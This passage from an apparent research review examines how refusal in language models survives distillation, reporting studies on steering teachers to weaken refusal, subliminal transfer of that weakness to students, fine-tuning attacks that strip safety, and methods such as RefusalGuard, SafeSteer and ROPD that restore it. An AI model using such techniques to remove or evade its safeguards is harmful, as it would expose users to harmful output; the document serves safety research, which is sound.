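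Only some kinds of refusal became less common. When the prompt included examples of protecting personal data, the distilled models leaked it 5.1% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the instruction-tuned models. But the distilled models refused only 8.2% of questions about events after their training data ended, while the instruction-tuned models refused 24.5%. This fits the evidence from Joad and colleagues that safety refusals and refusals for lack of information depend partly on different directions, though Kini and colleagues didn't measure any directions.

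Kini and colleagues propose the KL divergence from the instruction-tuned model as a warning sign, but it doesn't work well across different kinds of prompt. For a distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the divergence was 357 on prompts that test for toxic language and 27 on the harmless ethics questions. Yet across the distilled models, average toxicity rose only from 17.7% to 20.3%, while refusals of the ethics questions increased about sixtyfold.

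If a student started from a base model, it never had the refusals of an instruction-tuned model. Comparing the student with the instruction-tuned model then shows how much refusal the student failed to learn rather than how much it lost.

Refusal in these students may also work differently. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that whether R1-Distill-Llama-8B refuses depends largely on the opening sentence of its reasoning, while in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, refusal develops gradually. A single direction described refusal less cleanly in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models, and removing it also damaged general abilities. The paper suggests that a distilled student may copy the form of deliberation without its full function, but the two models differ in many ways besides distillation, so the comparison can't establish this. The refusal-suppression heads that Yin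 and colleagues found in two of the R1 students could also be part of the explanation.

Developers can also distill reasoning about safety. For *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) had seven reasoning models write safety reasoning and replies for labeled prompts, filtered out the unsafe replies, and trained six instruction-tuned students on the rest. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful replies to the training prompts, but their students weren't consistently safer. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) also found that the 32B R1 student was generally better at refusing than the 70B one.

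The choice of teacher had a clearer effect on other abilities. The 14B Qwen student lost 48% to 57% of its general performance when it learned from a 1.5B teacher. *ThinkSafe* (2026) similarly reports that safety data from another model family sometimes made R1 students safer but consistently reduced their reasoning performance.

Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight replies to each harmful prompt, and found that many prompts that had first received an unsafe reply now received mostly safe ones. They also compared the student's activations with those of the same model before distillation, and the two tended to be more similar for unsafe replies. Choosing the reply with the least similar activations reduced attack success by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark, while choosing at random made almost no difference.

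They conclude that the unsafe behavior comes from the original student and persists beneath the new reasoning. That may be right, but the unsafe replies could also resemble the original model's for a simpler reason. Distillation mainly taught these students to reason about safety and then refuse, so those replies will differ most from the original model's, whatever produces the unsafe ones. Either way, the students seem to have learned a new way of refusing without fully replacing their old behavior.

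### Inheriting weakened refusal

A student may also inherit weakened refusal from its teacher's replies to harmless prompts. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, tested this with Llama-2-7B Chat and Qwen2.5-7B. They weakened each teacher's refusal by pushing its activations away from refusal along a difference-in-means direction while it answered harmless prompts. They did this at several steering strengths and trained a separate student on the answers from each. A control student learned from the unmodified teacher's answers to the same prompts.

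They express the result as a transfer ratio:

τ = (student's ASR − control student's ASR) / (weakened teacher's ASR − normal teacher's ASR)

A ratio of 0 means the student inherited none of the weakening, and 1 means it inherited all of it. The table gives results on 100 JailbreakBench prompts and leaves out the mildest setting, where the teachers hardly changed and the ratio is unreliable.

| Model | Teacher's ASR (%) | Student's ASR (%) | Transfer ratio |
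|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, unmodified | 1 | 2 | – |
| Llama-2, weakened | 14 | 1 | −0.08 |
| Llama-2, weakened | 45 | 5 | 0.07 |
| Llama-2, weakened | 94 | 25 | 0.25 |
| Llama-2, weakened | 97 | 33 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5, unmodified | 4 | 6 | – |
| Qwen2.5, weakened | 23 | 12 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5, weakened | 59 | 25 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5, weakened | 83 | 41 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5, weakened | 92 | 60 | 0.61 |

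For the most weakened Qwen teacher, the ratio is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61. Llama students inherited almost none of the weakening until the teacher complied with nearly all harmful requests, while Qwen students inherited a substantial share from milder weakening. Fine-tuning on harmless answers does not by itself explain this effect, because the control students complied with only 2% and 6% of the requests. The largest differences are also well outside sampling error. The 95% interval for the Qwen student at 60% runs from 49.7% to 69.4%, compared with 2.8% to 12.5% for its control.

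It is less certain how the weakness reached the students. König and colleagues call the transfer subliminal because all the prompts were harmless. But the weakened teachers may still have written noticeably differently, for example with fewer warnings or more eager openings, and the students could have learned a generally more compliant style. Pushing the teachers along random directions would show whether the effect depends on the refusal direction, but König and colleagues leave this control for future work. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were degenerate, so its ratio of 0.25 is more reliable than the 0.32.

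Filtering the training data may not prevent this kind of inheritance. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) trained students on records of a biased teacher agent carrying out safe tasks. The students acquired the teacher's preference for an unsafe action even though the records had been through strict keyword filters.

The effect may be limited to closely related models. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), researchers have not observed hidden transfer when teacher and student started from different models. In König's experiment, both were 7B models from the same family, so the student was no smaller than the teacher. Students distilled for compression usually differ from their teachers in size and starting weights, so the ratios of 0.25 to 0.61 may not apply to them.

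## How can a teacher's internal components be matched to a smaller student's?

Budathoki and colleagues compared each distilled student's refusal direction with that student's own direction before training. Comparing it with the teacher's direction would reveal more about what the student inherited, but the two vectors usually have different numbers of coordinates, so their cosine similarity is undefined. For example, the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates in Llama-3.1-8B and 3,072 in Llama-3.2-3B.

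Even if the teacher and student had equal widths, the cosine between their refusal directions wouldn't show whether they match, because coordinate 17 in one model has no particular relation to coordinate 17 in a model trained separately. Suppose two models do exactly the same computation but store their coordinates in a different order, so that the refusal direction is (3, 4, 0) in one and (0, 3, 4) in the other. The cosine is only 12/25, or 0.48, even though the models behave identically. Cosines make sense for quantized and pruned models because those models keep the original's coordinates.

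Matching attention heads is difficult for a similar reason. The teacher, Llama-3.1-8B, has 1,024 heads in 32 layers, and the student, Llama-3.2-3B, has 672 in 28, so some teacher heads can't each be matched to a different student head.

### Comparing models without shared coordinates

The simplest option is to run Arditi and colleagues' procedure on the student and see whether any direction passes the removal and addition tests. This works whatever the student's width, but, as with other compressed models, passing wouldn't show that the student uses the teacher's mechanism.

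Researchers could also check whether the two models rank prompts alike by projecting the same prompts onto each model's own refusal direction and computing a rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders match and −1 when they are reversed. A mix of harmful and harmless prompts mostly tests whether both models can tell the two kinds apart, which nearly any two chat models can. For example, if the teacher ranks three harmful prompts 1, 2, 3 and three harmless ones 4, 5, 6, while the student ranks them 3, 2, 1 and 6, 5, 4, the correlation over all six is 0.54, even though the models rank each group in opposite orders.

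Two further methods use the activations themselves. The first learns a map from one model's activation space to the other's. The second, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two spaces without a map.

### Carrying a direction through a learned map

To fit a map, researchers run the same text through both models and find the matrix A and offset p that best predict one model's activations from the other's:

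h_student ≈ A · h_teacher + p

A direction is a difference between activations, so the map's offset cancels and the teacher's direction r becomes A·r. For example, suppose A turns a three-dimensional vector (a, b, c) into (a + c, 2b). The teacher direction (1, 2, 2) becomes (3, 4), and if the student's own direction is (4, 3), the cosine between them is 0.96. But the same map turns (1, 0, −1) into (0, 0). Any linear map into a narrower space erases some directions, and going from 4,096 dimensions to 3,072 erases at least 1,024 independent ones.

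Several studies have transferred steering vectors (directions that change a model's behavior when added to its activations) between models of different widths, mostly from small to large. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes finding a vector in a small model and mapping it into a larger one, although its formula keeps the map's offset. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits its map without prompts, by matching the vectors that two models use to score the same output tokens. This map transferred steering vectors from the 1B and 3B Llama-3 models to the 8B one, with similar trends in most cases.

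A direction can transfer between models even when much of the surrounding activation doesn't. In *VERS* (2026), a direction from a 1.7B Qwen3 model reduced the length of reasoning and the number of paragraphs expressing doubt in every larger Qwen3 model tested, up to 235B parameters. The paper also uses a tool that describes activations in words and rebuilds them from the description. The tool recovered 63% of the variance in the 1.7B model, but only 33% to 39% when applied to two larger models through linear maps. The map supplied the direction, but the researchers had to tune the steering strength separately for each model.

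Layers also have to be matched. A common shortcut is to pair layers at the same relative depth, for example layer 16 of 32 with layer 14 of 28. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) instead trained a network that computes a weighted mixture of all the source model's layers for each target layer, then translates the mixture into the target's space. They fitted these maps for 42 ordered pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

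One test mapped activations from a larger model into a smaller one and checked how often the nearest neighbor of a mapped activation came from the same prompt. This happened 84.7% of the time when the layer pairing was learned, 75.7% when layers were paired by relative depth, and 63.4% when CKA set the weights. Each layer of the smaller model drew on several neighboring layers of the larger one, and restricting it to a single layer made the match worse. Teacher layer 12 may therefore have no single counterpart in the student.

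Tools built on one model also worked on another. A probe trained on a larger model to detect hallucinations scored 0.693 when applied to a smaller model's mapped activations, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Matching by relative depth gave 0.664. Steering vectors for refusal also transferred, and more effectively than with the simpler maps.

For refusal, the most informative version of this approach would map the teacher's refusal direction into the student, remove it there, and check whether the student stops refusing. The good results from this kind of test in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* raise the possibility that refusal directions carry over between models in general. If they do, success with a distilled student wouldn't show that the student got anything from its teacher. Running the same test on the student before distillation would provide a baseline.

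### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how closely the similarities between prompts' representations in one model match those in another, without requiring the models' coordinates to line up. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for comparing networks of different widths and networks trained from different starting points.

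Let X hold the student's activations, with one row per prompt and one column per coordinate, and let Y hold the teacher's for the same prompts. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. X and Y must have the same number of rows but can have any number of columns. If each model has just one coordinate, the formula reduces to the squared correlation, (x·y)² / (|x|²|y|²).

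If a student head gives (1, 0, −1) on three prompts and a teacher head gives (2, 0, −2), their dot product is 4 and their CKA is 16/(2 × 8) = 1. If the teacher head gives (1, −2, 1) instead, the dot product and CKA are both 0. If the student head gives (−1, 0, 1) and the teacher head gives (2, 0, −2), the dot product is −4, but CKA is again 1 because squaring removes the sign. CKA alone therefore can't distinguish this student head from the first one, even though, if these numbers were contributions to refusal, this one would oppose refusal where the teacher head promotes it.

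Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA so that its score doesn't change when the activation space is rotated, reflected (which includes reversing a sign) or uniformly rescaled. This makes it possible to compare models with unrelated coordinates. But a student head can also score 1 while writing its signal at a tenth of the teacher's strength, or along a direction that later layers don't read.

CKA can also be low when the models agree by another measure, such as rank correlation. If the teacher's projections for four prompts are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the student's are 1, 2, 3 and 10, the rank correlation is 1 but CKA is 0.78. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves the stronger result that two models can agree on the order of all the distances between inputs and still fail a CKA criterion.

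### How high is a high CKA?

With too few prompts, CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated data. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured a CKA of 0.976 between two independent sets of random activations with 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions. Random vectors are nearly perpendicular in so many dimensions, so in both sets each sample resembles only itself. Debiased CKA, a corrected version of the formula, gave 0.001.

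For random data of this kind, the uncorrected score is roughly d/(d + n), where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of samples. Here that gives 8,192/8,392 = 0.976. Single heads are much narrower than the residual stream, so two heads with 128 coordinates each would score about 0.2 by chance on 500 prompts, but about 0.8 on a batch of 32.

Even after the bias is corrected, a high CKA score doesn't show that two models are closely related. Tang and colleagues compared seven pretrained models from different releases, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen, on 200 questions. Debiased CKA between pairs ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 and averaged 0.69. The average was 0.46 when the weights were reset to random values, so the shared architecture explains only part of the similarity. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B was slightly more similar to the base version of Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than to its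 own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

A CKA of 0.7 between a teacher's layer and a student's is about what two unrelated models would give. The score becomes informative when researchers also report it for components that shouldn't match, or for the same student before distillation.

### What ordinary students do with a teacher's heads

Matching a teacher's components to a student's assumes that the student has counterparts for them. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) examined how ordinary distillation changes a teacher's components by comparing GPT2 (12 layers) with its student DistilGPT2 (6 layers). The main task was to continue a number sequence scattered through short sentences, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." They replaced each component's output with an average from scrambled prompts and measured how much the correct token's lead over a wrong one fell.

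The student had no counterpart to the teacher's layer 1 head that links each number to the one before it. One MLP block in the student resembled two in the teacher and seemed to perform the functions of both. The student's remaining heads mattered more.

| Role of the head | Teacher's lead lost (%) | Student's lead lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linking repeated items | 27.8 | No such head |
| Detecting numbers | 33.2 | 87.7 |
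| Moving numbers to the last token | 41.6 | 72.8 |
| Computing the next number | 34.9 | 77.6 |

The contrast is smaller in absolute terms than in percentages, because the student started with a smaller lead (3.75 against the teacher's 6.11). Without the head that moves numbers, the student's lead fell by about 2.7 points and the teacher's by about 2.5. The drops differ more for detecting numbers (3.3 against 2.0) and for computing the next one (2.9 against 2.1).

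Haskins and Adams found that the average loss per component rose by a factor of 4.0 in DistilGPT2, 2.7 in DistilBERT, and 2.6 in a 4B model that NVIDIA made by removing half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and distilling. Some increase is expected because a smaller model spreads the same work over fewer components. But halving the number of layers might be expected only to double the loss, so having fewer components probably doesn't explain the whole increase. None of these tests involved refusal, but a student that relied on a few heads for refusal in this way would have less redundancy if someone later pruned or quantized it.

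To compare the models automatically, Haskins and Adams pair each teacher component with the student component it most resembles. They multiply the pair's similarity S by the agreement between their influence on the task, I, scaled so that each model's most important component has an influence of 1:

score = S · (1 − |I_teacher − I_student|)

A pair with a similarity of 0.9 and influences of 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The model's score is the average over all pairs. The similarity is a cosine, which can be computed here only because each student is as wide as its teacher.

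High scores on this measure need the same caution as high CKA scores. GPT2 and DistilBERT scored 0.77, although they aren't teacher and student and don't process text in the same order. GPT2 and its student DistilGPT2 scored 0.94 on sequences written as words, even though the student couldn't do the task. GPT2 favored the right answer by 3.8 points, while DistilGPT2 favored the wrong one by 1.6.

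### Training a student to match chosen heads

In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) make matching the components part of the training. They tested the method on entity tracking and theory of mind, not on refusal. In entity tracking, the model reads which object is in which box and must name the contents of one box. In theory of mind, it must say what a character believes after something changes out of the character's sight.

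The paper sets three conditions for using the method. The developer must have access to the teacher's internals, there must be a known circuit (a set of components that plausibly produces the ability), and the student must already have a weak version of the ability. For refusal, the first condition would rule out using o1-mini as a teacher for outsiders, who see only its replies. The third would rule out a base model that hardly refuses as a student.

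The teacher was an 8B Llama-3 model, fine-tuned on arithmetic for entity tracking, because earlier work had found that this strengthens the relevant circuit, and on general instructions for theory of mind. The students were 3B and 1B base models. The researchers first located the important heads by patching. They then ablated each one, replacing its output with its average, and recorded the accuracy that remained. Each student head gets the teacher head with the most similar ablation impact:

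distance = |(P_student − P_student without head) − (P_student − P_teacher without head)|

Both impacts are measured from the student's accuracy, P_student, so it cancels, leaving only the difference between the two ablated models' accuracies. Suppose the student scores 0.72, and 0.62 without a certain head. The teacher scores 0.85, falling to 0.75 without head A and to 0.63 without head B. Removing head A lowers the teacher's accuracy by 0.10, the same drop as in the student, but the formula matches the student's head to head B because 0.63 is closer to 0.62. Two heads with quite different functions could also lower accuracy by the same amount when removed. Wadhwa and colleagues describe the mapping as heuristic.

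Training then minimizes a combined loss:

L = L_task + λ · Σ(1 − CKA), summed over the matched pairs

L_task is the cross-entropy on the teacher's answers, and λ was 0.5. With a task loss of 0.4 and two pairs whose CKA is 0.7 and 0.9, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.6. Training changes only the weights of the circuit's heads, which make up 11% to 15% of the student's heads. The table gives accuracy for the whole student model. The teachers scored 0.85 on entity tracking and 0.76 on theory of mind.

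| Training | Entity tracking, 3B | Entity tracking, 1B | Theory of mind, 3B | Theory of mind, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| All weights, teacher's answers | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| All weights, teacher's probabilities | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Circuit heads, teacher's answers | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Same, plus CKA on random pairs of heads | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
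| Same, plus CKA on whole layers | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Same, plus CKA on matched heads | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

Matched heads gave the best result in every column. Their advantage over ordinary distillation was statistically significant, but for the 3B student on theory of mind, their advantage over whole-layer matching was not. Some baseline results differ by 0.01 or 0.02 between the paper's tables, so the smallest gaps are weak evidence. Random pairing left every student worse than before training, and the harm was far larger than the gain from good matching.

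Training the 3B student with CKA but without the task loss raised its score only to 0.73 on entity tracking and lowered it to 0.55 on theory of mind. This is probably because Wadhwa and colleagues take each head's activation before the matrix that writes it into the residual stream, so the CKA term doesn't measure what the head adds to the stream or with what sign. Only the task loss penalizes a head for pushing the model toward a wrong answer.

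### Did the mechanism carry over?

Better accuracy doesn't prove that the student works as the teacher does, so Wadhwa and colleagues examined the 1B student's internals on entity tracking. On 500 new prompts, the average CKA of the 34 matched pairs had risen from 0.37 to 0.71, compared with 0.41 after training on answers alone. Pairs that the method hadn't matched stayed between 0.30 and 0.35, which shows that the heads became similar specifically to their assigned partners. But training directly optimized the matched pairs' CKA, so the rise mainly shows that the optimization worked and generalized to new prompts.

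Two other tests measured quantities that the loss doesn't include. The first covered three matched pairs whose teacher heads fetch the object's name. The student heads' attention to the correct object rose from 0.37 to 0.56, compared with 0.44 when the student trained on answers alone. The second test repeated the patching to measure each head's causal effect on the answer. Across the 34 pairs, the rank correlation between the student heads' effects and the teacher heads' effects rose from 0.18 to 0.55, compared with 0.27 for training on answers alone.

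The causal scores are the best evidence that the student learned part of the teacher's method, but the match is partial and the sample is small. Assuming the pairs are independent, the correlation of 0.55 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.75, which just includes the 0.27 from ordinary training. Training more students with different random seeds would show whether the difference is reliable.

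The entity-tracking circuit was also a good target for the method, because the teacher still scored 0.81, down from 0.85, when every head outside the circuit was ablated. Refusal heads are a less certain target, and the random pairings show how harmful a wrong match can be.

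## Which distillation methods try to preserve refusal, and what have they shown?

Circuit Distillation identified a teacher's entity-tracking heads and trained a student to reproduce them, but no published experiment seems to have done the same for refusal heads. Among existing methods for refusal, one penalizes changes along refusal directions, others use such directions to build a teacher or filter training data, and some train the student only to match the teacher's outputs. None of these methods was tested with a student smaller than its teacher, so the results show how training can protect, strengthen or restore refusal, but not whether refusal survives compression.

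### Penalizing changes along refusal directions

The most direct use of refusal directions is in a fine-tuning method that has no teacher. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, freeze an aligned chat model and train small modules that edit its activations at chosen layers. They first find a refusal cone at each of these layers, following Wollschläger and colleagues, and build a matrix B whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the cone. If a module changes an activation by δ, the loss is

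L = L_task + λ · ‖BBᵀδ‖²

The second term penalizes only the part of the edit that lies in the refusal subspace. It is averaged over the edited tokens and summed over the layers. If the subspace is the single direction (0.6, 0.8), an edit of (1, 2) extends 2.2 along it and adds 2.2² = 4.84 to the penalty. An edit of (4, −3) is more than twice as long but adds nothing, because it is perpendicular to that direction.

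Asif and Amiri tested RefusalGuard by fine-tuning several Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on just ten harmful examples. The table compares it with LoRA, a standard method that trains small added matrices, used here without any protection for refusal. All figures are percentages. "Top harm" is the share of replies given the highest or nearly the highest harm rating.

| Model and benchmark | LoRA, ASR | RefusalGuard, ASR | LoRA, top harm | RefusalGuard, top harm |
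|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench | 69.0 | 1.3 | 67.0 | 22.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, DirectHarm4 | 67.5 | 2.9 | 65.5 | 35.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, JailbreakBench | 74.0 | 3.0 | 69.0 | 25.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 70.5 | 0.9 | 67.0 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DirectHarm4 | 69.0 | 2.0 | 65.5 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JailbreakBench | 75.0 | 1.8 | 69.0 | 23.0 |

The two safety measures are hard to reconcile. The paper reports that RefusalGuard models refused at least 97% of these requests, yet 21% to 36% of their replies received the top harm rating. At least a fifth of all replies must therefore have been counted as both refusals and highly harmful. RefusalGuard still does much better than LoRA on either measure, but its near-zero attack success rate (ASR) may be too optimistic. On DirectHarm4, the competing method RepBend had fewer top harm ratings than RefusalGuard in both models (28.0% and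 26.5%).

The penalty itself seems to matter, because Llama also lost its refusals when Asif and Amiri trained the same kind of module without it. Testing a penalty on a random subspace of the same size would show whether the penalty has to target the refusal directions or whether any restriction on the edits would help.

RefusalGuard models scored 6 to 10 points lower than LoRA models on tests of mathematics, instruction following and reasoning. The main comparison doesn't include the unmodified models, so it doesn't show how much ability fine-tuning removed. The safety measures all use harmful prompts, so they can't detect over-refusal.

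Developers could add this penalty to a distillation loss if the student begins as a copy of the teacher, for example when they retrain a pruned model. It wouldn't work directly on a narrower student, whose activations have different coordinates.

### A teacher steered towards refusal

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) makes a teacher by adding a model's own refusal direction at one layer, for every token. The student starts as an unsteered copy of the same model. It writes replies to 100 harmful prompts and learns from the teacher's next-token probabilities at each position in those replies. Training on the student's own text is called on-policy distillation.

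The steered teacher refuses 97% to 100% of harmless instructions, so a student that copied it completely would refuse them too. Li and colleagues therefore restrict the loss to 50 "safety tokens". They have the teacher respond to harmless prompts and, at each position in the response, list the 200 tokens whose probability steering raises most. The 50 tokens that appear on the most lists form the set S. If they use only the first position, S contains openings such as "I" and "Sorry". If they use the first five to seven, it also includes words such as "illegal" and "unethical".

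With p_s for the student's probability of a token and p_t for the teacher's, the loss at each position is

L = Σ p_s log(p_s / p_t), summed over the tokens in S

Because this loss leaves out the rest of the vocabulary, each term is lowest when p_s equals p_t/e, or about 37% of the teacher's probability. If the teacher gives "I" a probability of 0.9, the term is −0.22 when the student gives it 0.1, −0.33 at 0.33, and 0 at 0.9. A student can therefore get a lower loss by giving the included tokens less probability than the teacher does than by matching the teacher exactly.

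This may help explain why the student doesn't learn to refuse everything, although training only on harmful prompts probably helps too. When Li and colleagues rescaled the 50 probabilities to sum to 1, which makes an exact match optimal again, ASR fell further in three of four models, but general ability fell in all four, by up to 4.8 points.

The table gives the main results in percent. ASR is averaged over seven benchmarks and general ability over five. The last two columns show the share of 805 harmless AlpacaEval instructions that the models refused.

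| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Ability before | Ability after | Harmless refused before | Harmless refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87 | 0.91 | 71.7 | 71.4 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59 | 1.48 | 68.9 | 69.2 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26 | 4.06 | 63.6 | 62.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75 | 3.54 | 63.6 | 63.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

SafeSteer clearly improved the Qwen models but did little for Llama-3-8B. Li and colleagues trained the Llama models at a tenth of the Qwen learning rate, which may explain part of the difference. Most of these figures come from greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, but refusals of harmless requests and AlpacaEval, one of the five ability benchmarks, were measured with random sampling. In a second set of results, with random sampling, Llama-3.2-3B's general ability fell from 60.1 to 55.6, and its MATH score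 fell from 35.4 to 23.8.

Refusals of harmless instructions roughly doubled in the Qwen models, from 18 to 32 and from 11 to 22. Some of these may not be real refusals, because the phrase matcher counts any reply containing "illegal" or "unethical" as a refusal, and SafeSteer trains on both words. AlpacaEval consists mostly of ordinary instructions, so XSTest's safe prompts would be a harder test.

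The experiments don't establish that steering makes a better teacher. Li and colleagues found that the steered teacher had a lower ASR than one with a safety system prompt, but so would a teacher that refuses nearly everything. To test whether steering makes a better teacher, they would need to train a student from each teacher and compare the students' ASR and over-refusal. They could also remove the refusal direction from the trained students to see whether the added refusals depend on it.

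### A refusal feature in the teacher's training

Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal-Feature-guided Teacher for Safe Finetuning via Data Filtering and Alignment Distillation*, address a different problem, in which customers send a company data for fine-tuning and some of the examples are harmful. They train a teacher on 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts with answers. Its loss also includes a term based on the difference-in-means R, which they recompute at intervals during training:

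L = L_CE + λ(|1 + cos(h_harmless, R)| + |1 − cos(h_harmful, R)|)

L_CE is the cross-entropy on the replies, and h is the activation at the last prompt token. The added term pushes harmful prompts towards a cosine of 1 with R and harmless ones towards −1. If R is (3, 4) and h is (4, 3) for a harmful prompt and (1, −1) for a harmless one, the cosines are 0.96 and −0.14. The term is then 0.04 + 0.86, mostly from the harmless prompt.

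This teacher filters out customer examples whose activations are too close to R. It also supplies next-token probabilities on the original safety data, which the student learns to match through a KL loss. The student's loss has no term for R or any other activation. The student starts as a base model, so it has to learn most of its refusal during this training.

When 10% of the customer data was harmful, the method reduced the share of harmful replies from 16.7% to 0.5% in Llama-3-8B, from 26.4% to 1.3% in Gemma-2-9B and from 37.9% to 0.6% in Qwen2-7B. The comparison models had ordinary safety training before fine-tuning on the customer data. Accuracy on the customer's task, school mathematics, rose by 3 to 8 points.

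Ham and colleagues also tested the filter and the teacher's probabilities separately in Llama. Without the probabilities, the student learned from written refusals in the same safety data.

| Filter | Teacher's probabilities | Harmful replies (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 14.0 | 48.7 |
| Yes | No | 0.7 | 47.3 |
| No | Yes | 8.9 | 46.6 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 49.0 |

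The filter accounts for nearly all the gain in safety. With it, adding the teacher's probabilities prevents only two more harmful replies in 1,000. Distillation helps more without the filter, but the model still gives harmful replies to 8.9% of test prompts.

The filter also discards some harmless data. It kept over 95% of harmless prompts in three datasets but only 77% in AlpacaEval. The main experiments don't test whether the student models also refuse such prompts.

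### Representation matching, switched off

SafeGene includes an option for matching internal representations, but its reported experiments don't use it. Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, fine-tune a safe model on 320 harmful examples to make an unsafe copy. They then train an adapter, a set of small matrices added to the model's weights, to make the copy behave like the original again. The loss is

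L = 1.0 · L_CE + 1.0 · L_KL + 0.0 · L_repr + 0.5 · L_benign

The first two terms train the copy on safe replies and on the original's probabilities for harmful prompts. L_repr would match the two models' activations, but the paper lists its weight as zero. L_benign trains the copy on harmless examples.

Developers can reuse the adapter on other fine-tuned versions of the same model. Wang and colleagues keep the 70% of layers whose activation strength differs most between harmful and harmless prompts, then adjust one number per layer using 64 examples of each kind.

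Across five models and four tasks, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate (ASR) from 32.2% to 39.9%, and the adapter lowered it to 28.4%. The reduction ranged from 4.4 points in Llama-3-8B to 21.5 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Task accuracy hardly changed (90.1% before and after). The researchers didn't measure over-refusal and advise developers to check for it.

The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. For Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning, the main judge gave an ASR of about 43%, but a second judge labeled only 80 of 2,400 replies as successful attacks, or 3%. By both measures, the adapter made the model safer. On AdvBench, unmodified Llama-3-8B had an ASR of 33.5% here and 0.19% in the SafeSteer experiments, so comparing these methods by their published ASRs would be misleading.

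### Matching outputs only

Distillation can restore refusal without reference to a model's internal components. In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) study models that an attacker has fine-tuned both to perform a useful task and to comply with harmful requests. Their method, routed distillation (ROPD), starts with a copy of the attacked model as the student and trains it with two teachers. The original aligned model supplies target probabilities for harmful prompts, and the attacked model supplies them for task prompts.

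At each position, the loss covers the K tokens that the teacher considers most likely (50 in the main recipe) and treats all the others as a single item:

L = Σ q log(q/p) + q_rest log(q_rest/p_rest)

Here q is the teacher's probability and p is the student's. The last term accounts for the remaining probability, so this loss, unlike SafeSteer's, is lowest when the student matches the teacher on the top tokens.

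The table gives results for models trained to write SQL database queries. The attack, repair and test all used the model's own chat template. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Original ASR | ASR after attack | ASR after ROPD | SQL accuracy after attack | SQL accuracy after ROPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.7 | 62.1 | 2.4 | 61.1 | 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3 | 61.6 | 7.9 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
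| Gemma-2-9B | 2.4 | 63.3 | 5.3 | 69.3 | 68.9 |

ROPD restored most of the lost refusal with almost no loss in task performance. Guo and colleagues report only task scores and attack success rates, so the recovery may have come with some over-refusal. The student may have kept much of its original refusal mechanism despite the attacker's changes, which would make restoring refusal easier than teaching it to a new model.

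ASR still depends on the prompt format. When Guo and colleagues tested the repaired Llama with a minimal template, its ASR rose to 19.7%. The original model's ASR with that template was 18.6%, so the student had mostly inherited its teacher's weakness, although they present the result as a limit on how robust such repairs are. When they did the repair in the minimal template and tested in the chat template the attacker had used, ASR stayed at 26.0% even with all 6,500 training examples.

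Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, transfer refusal between models with different pretraining. Their teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, was trained on web text in which its developers had rewritten unsafe documents as safe explanations, refusals or educational articles. The students are ordinary pretrained models of the same size or larger, up to Llama-3-8B. Each student writes replies to safety-related prompts, and the loss is the reverse KL divergence from the teacher over the student's most likely tokens. If the two models use different tokenizers, the method first aligns their tokens.

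The method aims to make refusal survive later training. All the models also went through the same conventional safety training. Fine-tuning on school mathematics then raised the average attack success rate (ASR) of the 1.7B student by 5.0 points, compared with 11.6 for the same model without distillation. The student averaged 48.2% on three tests of general ability, compared with 27.4% for the teacher, but those tests don't measure over-refusal.

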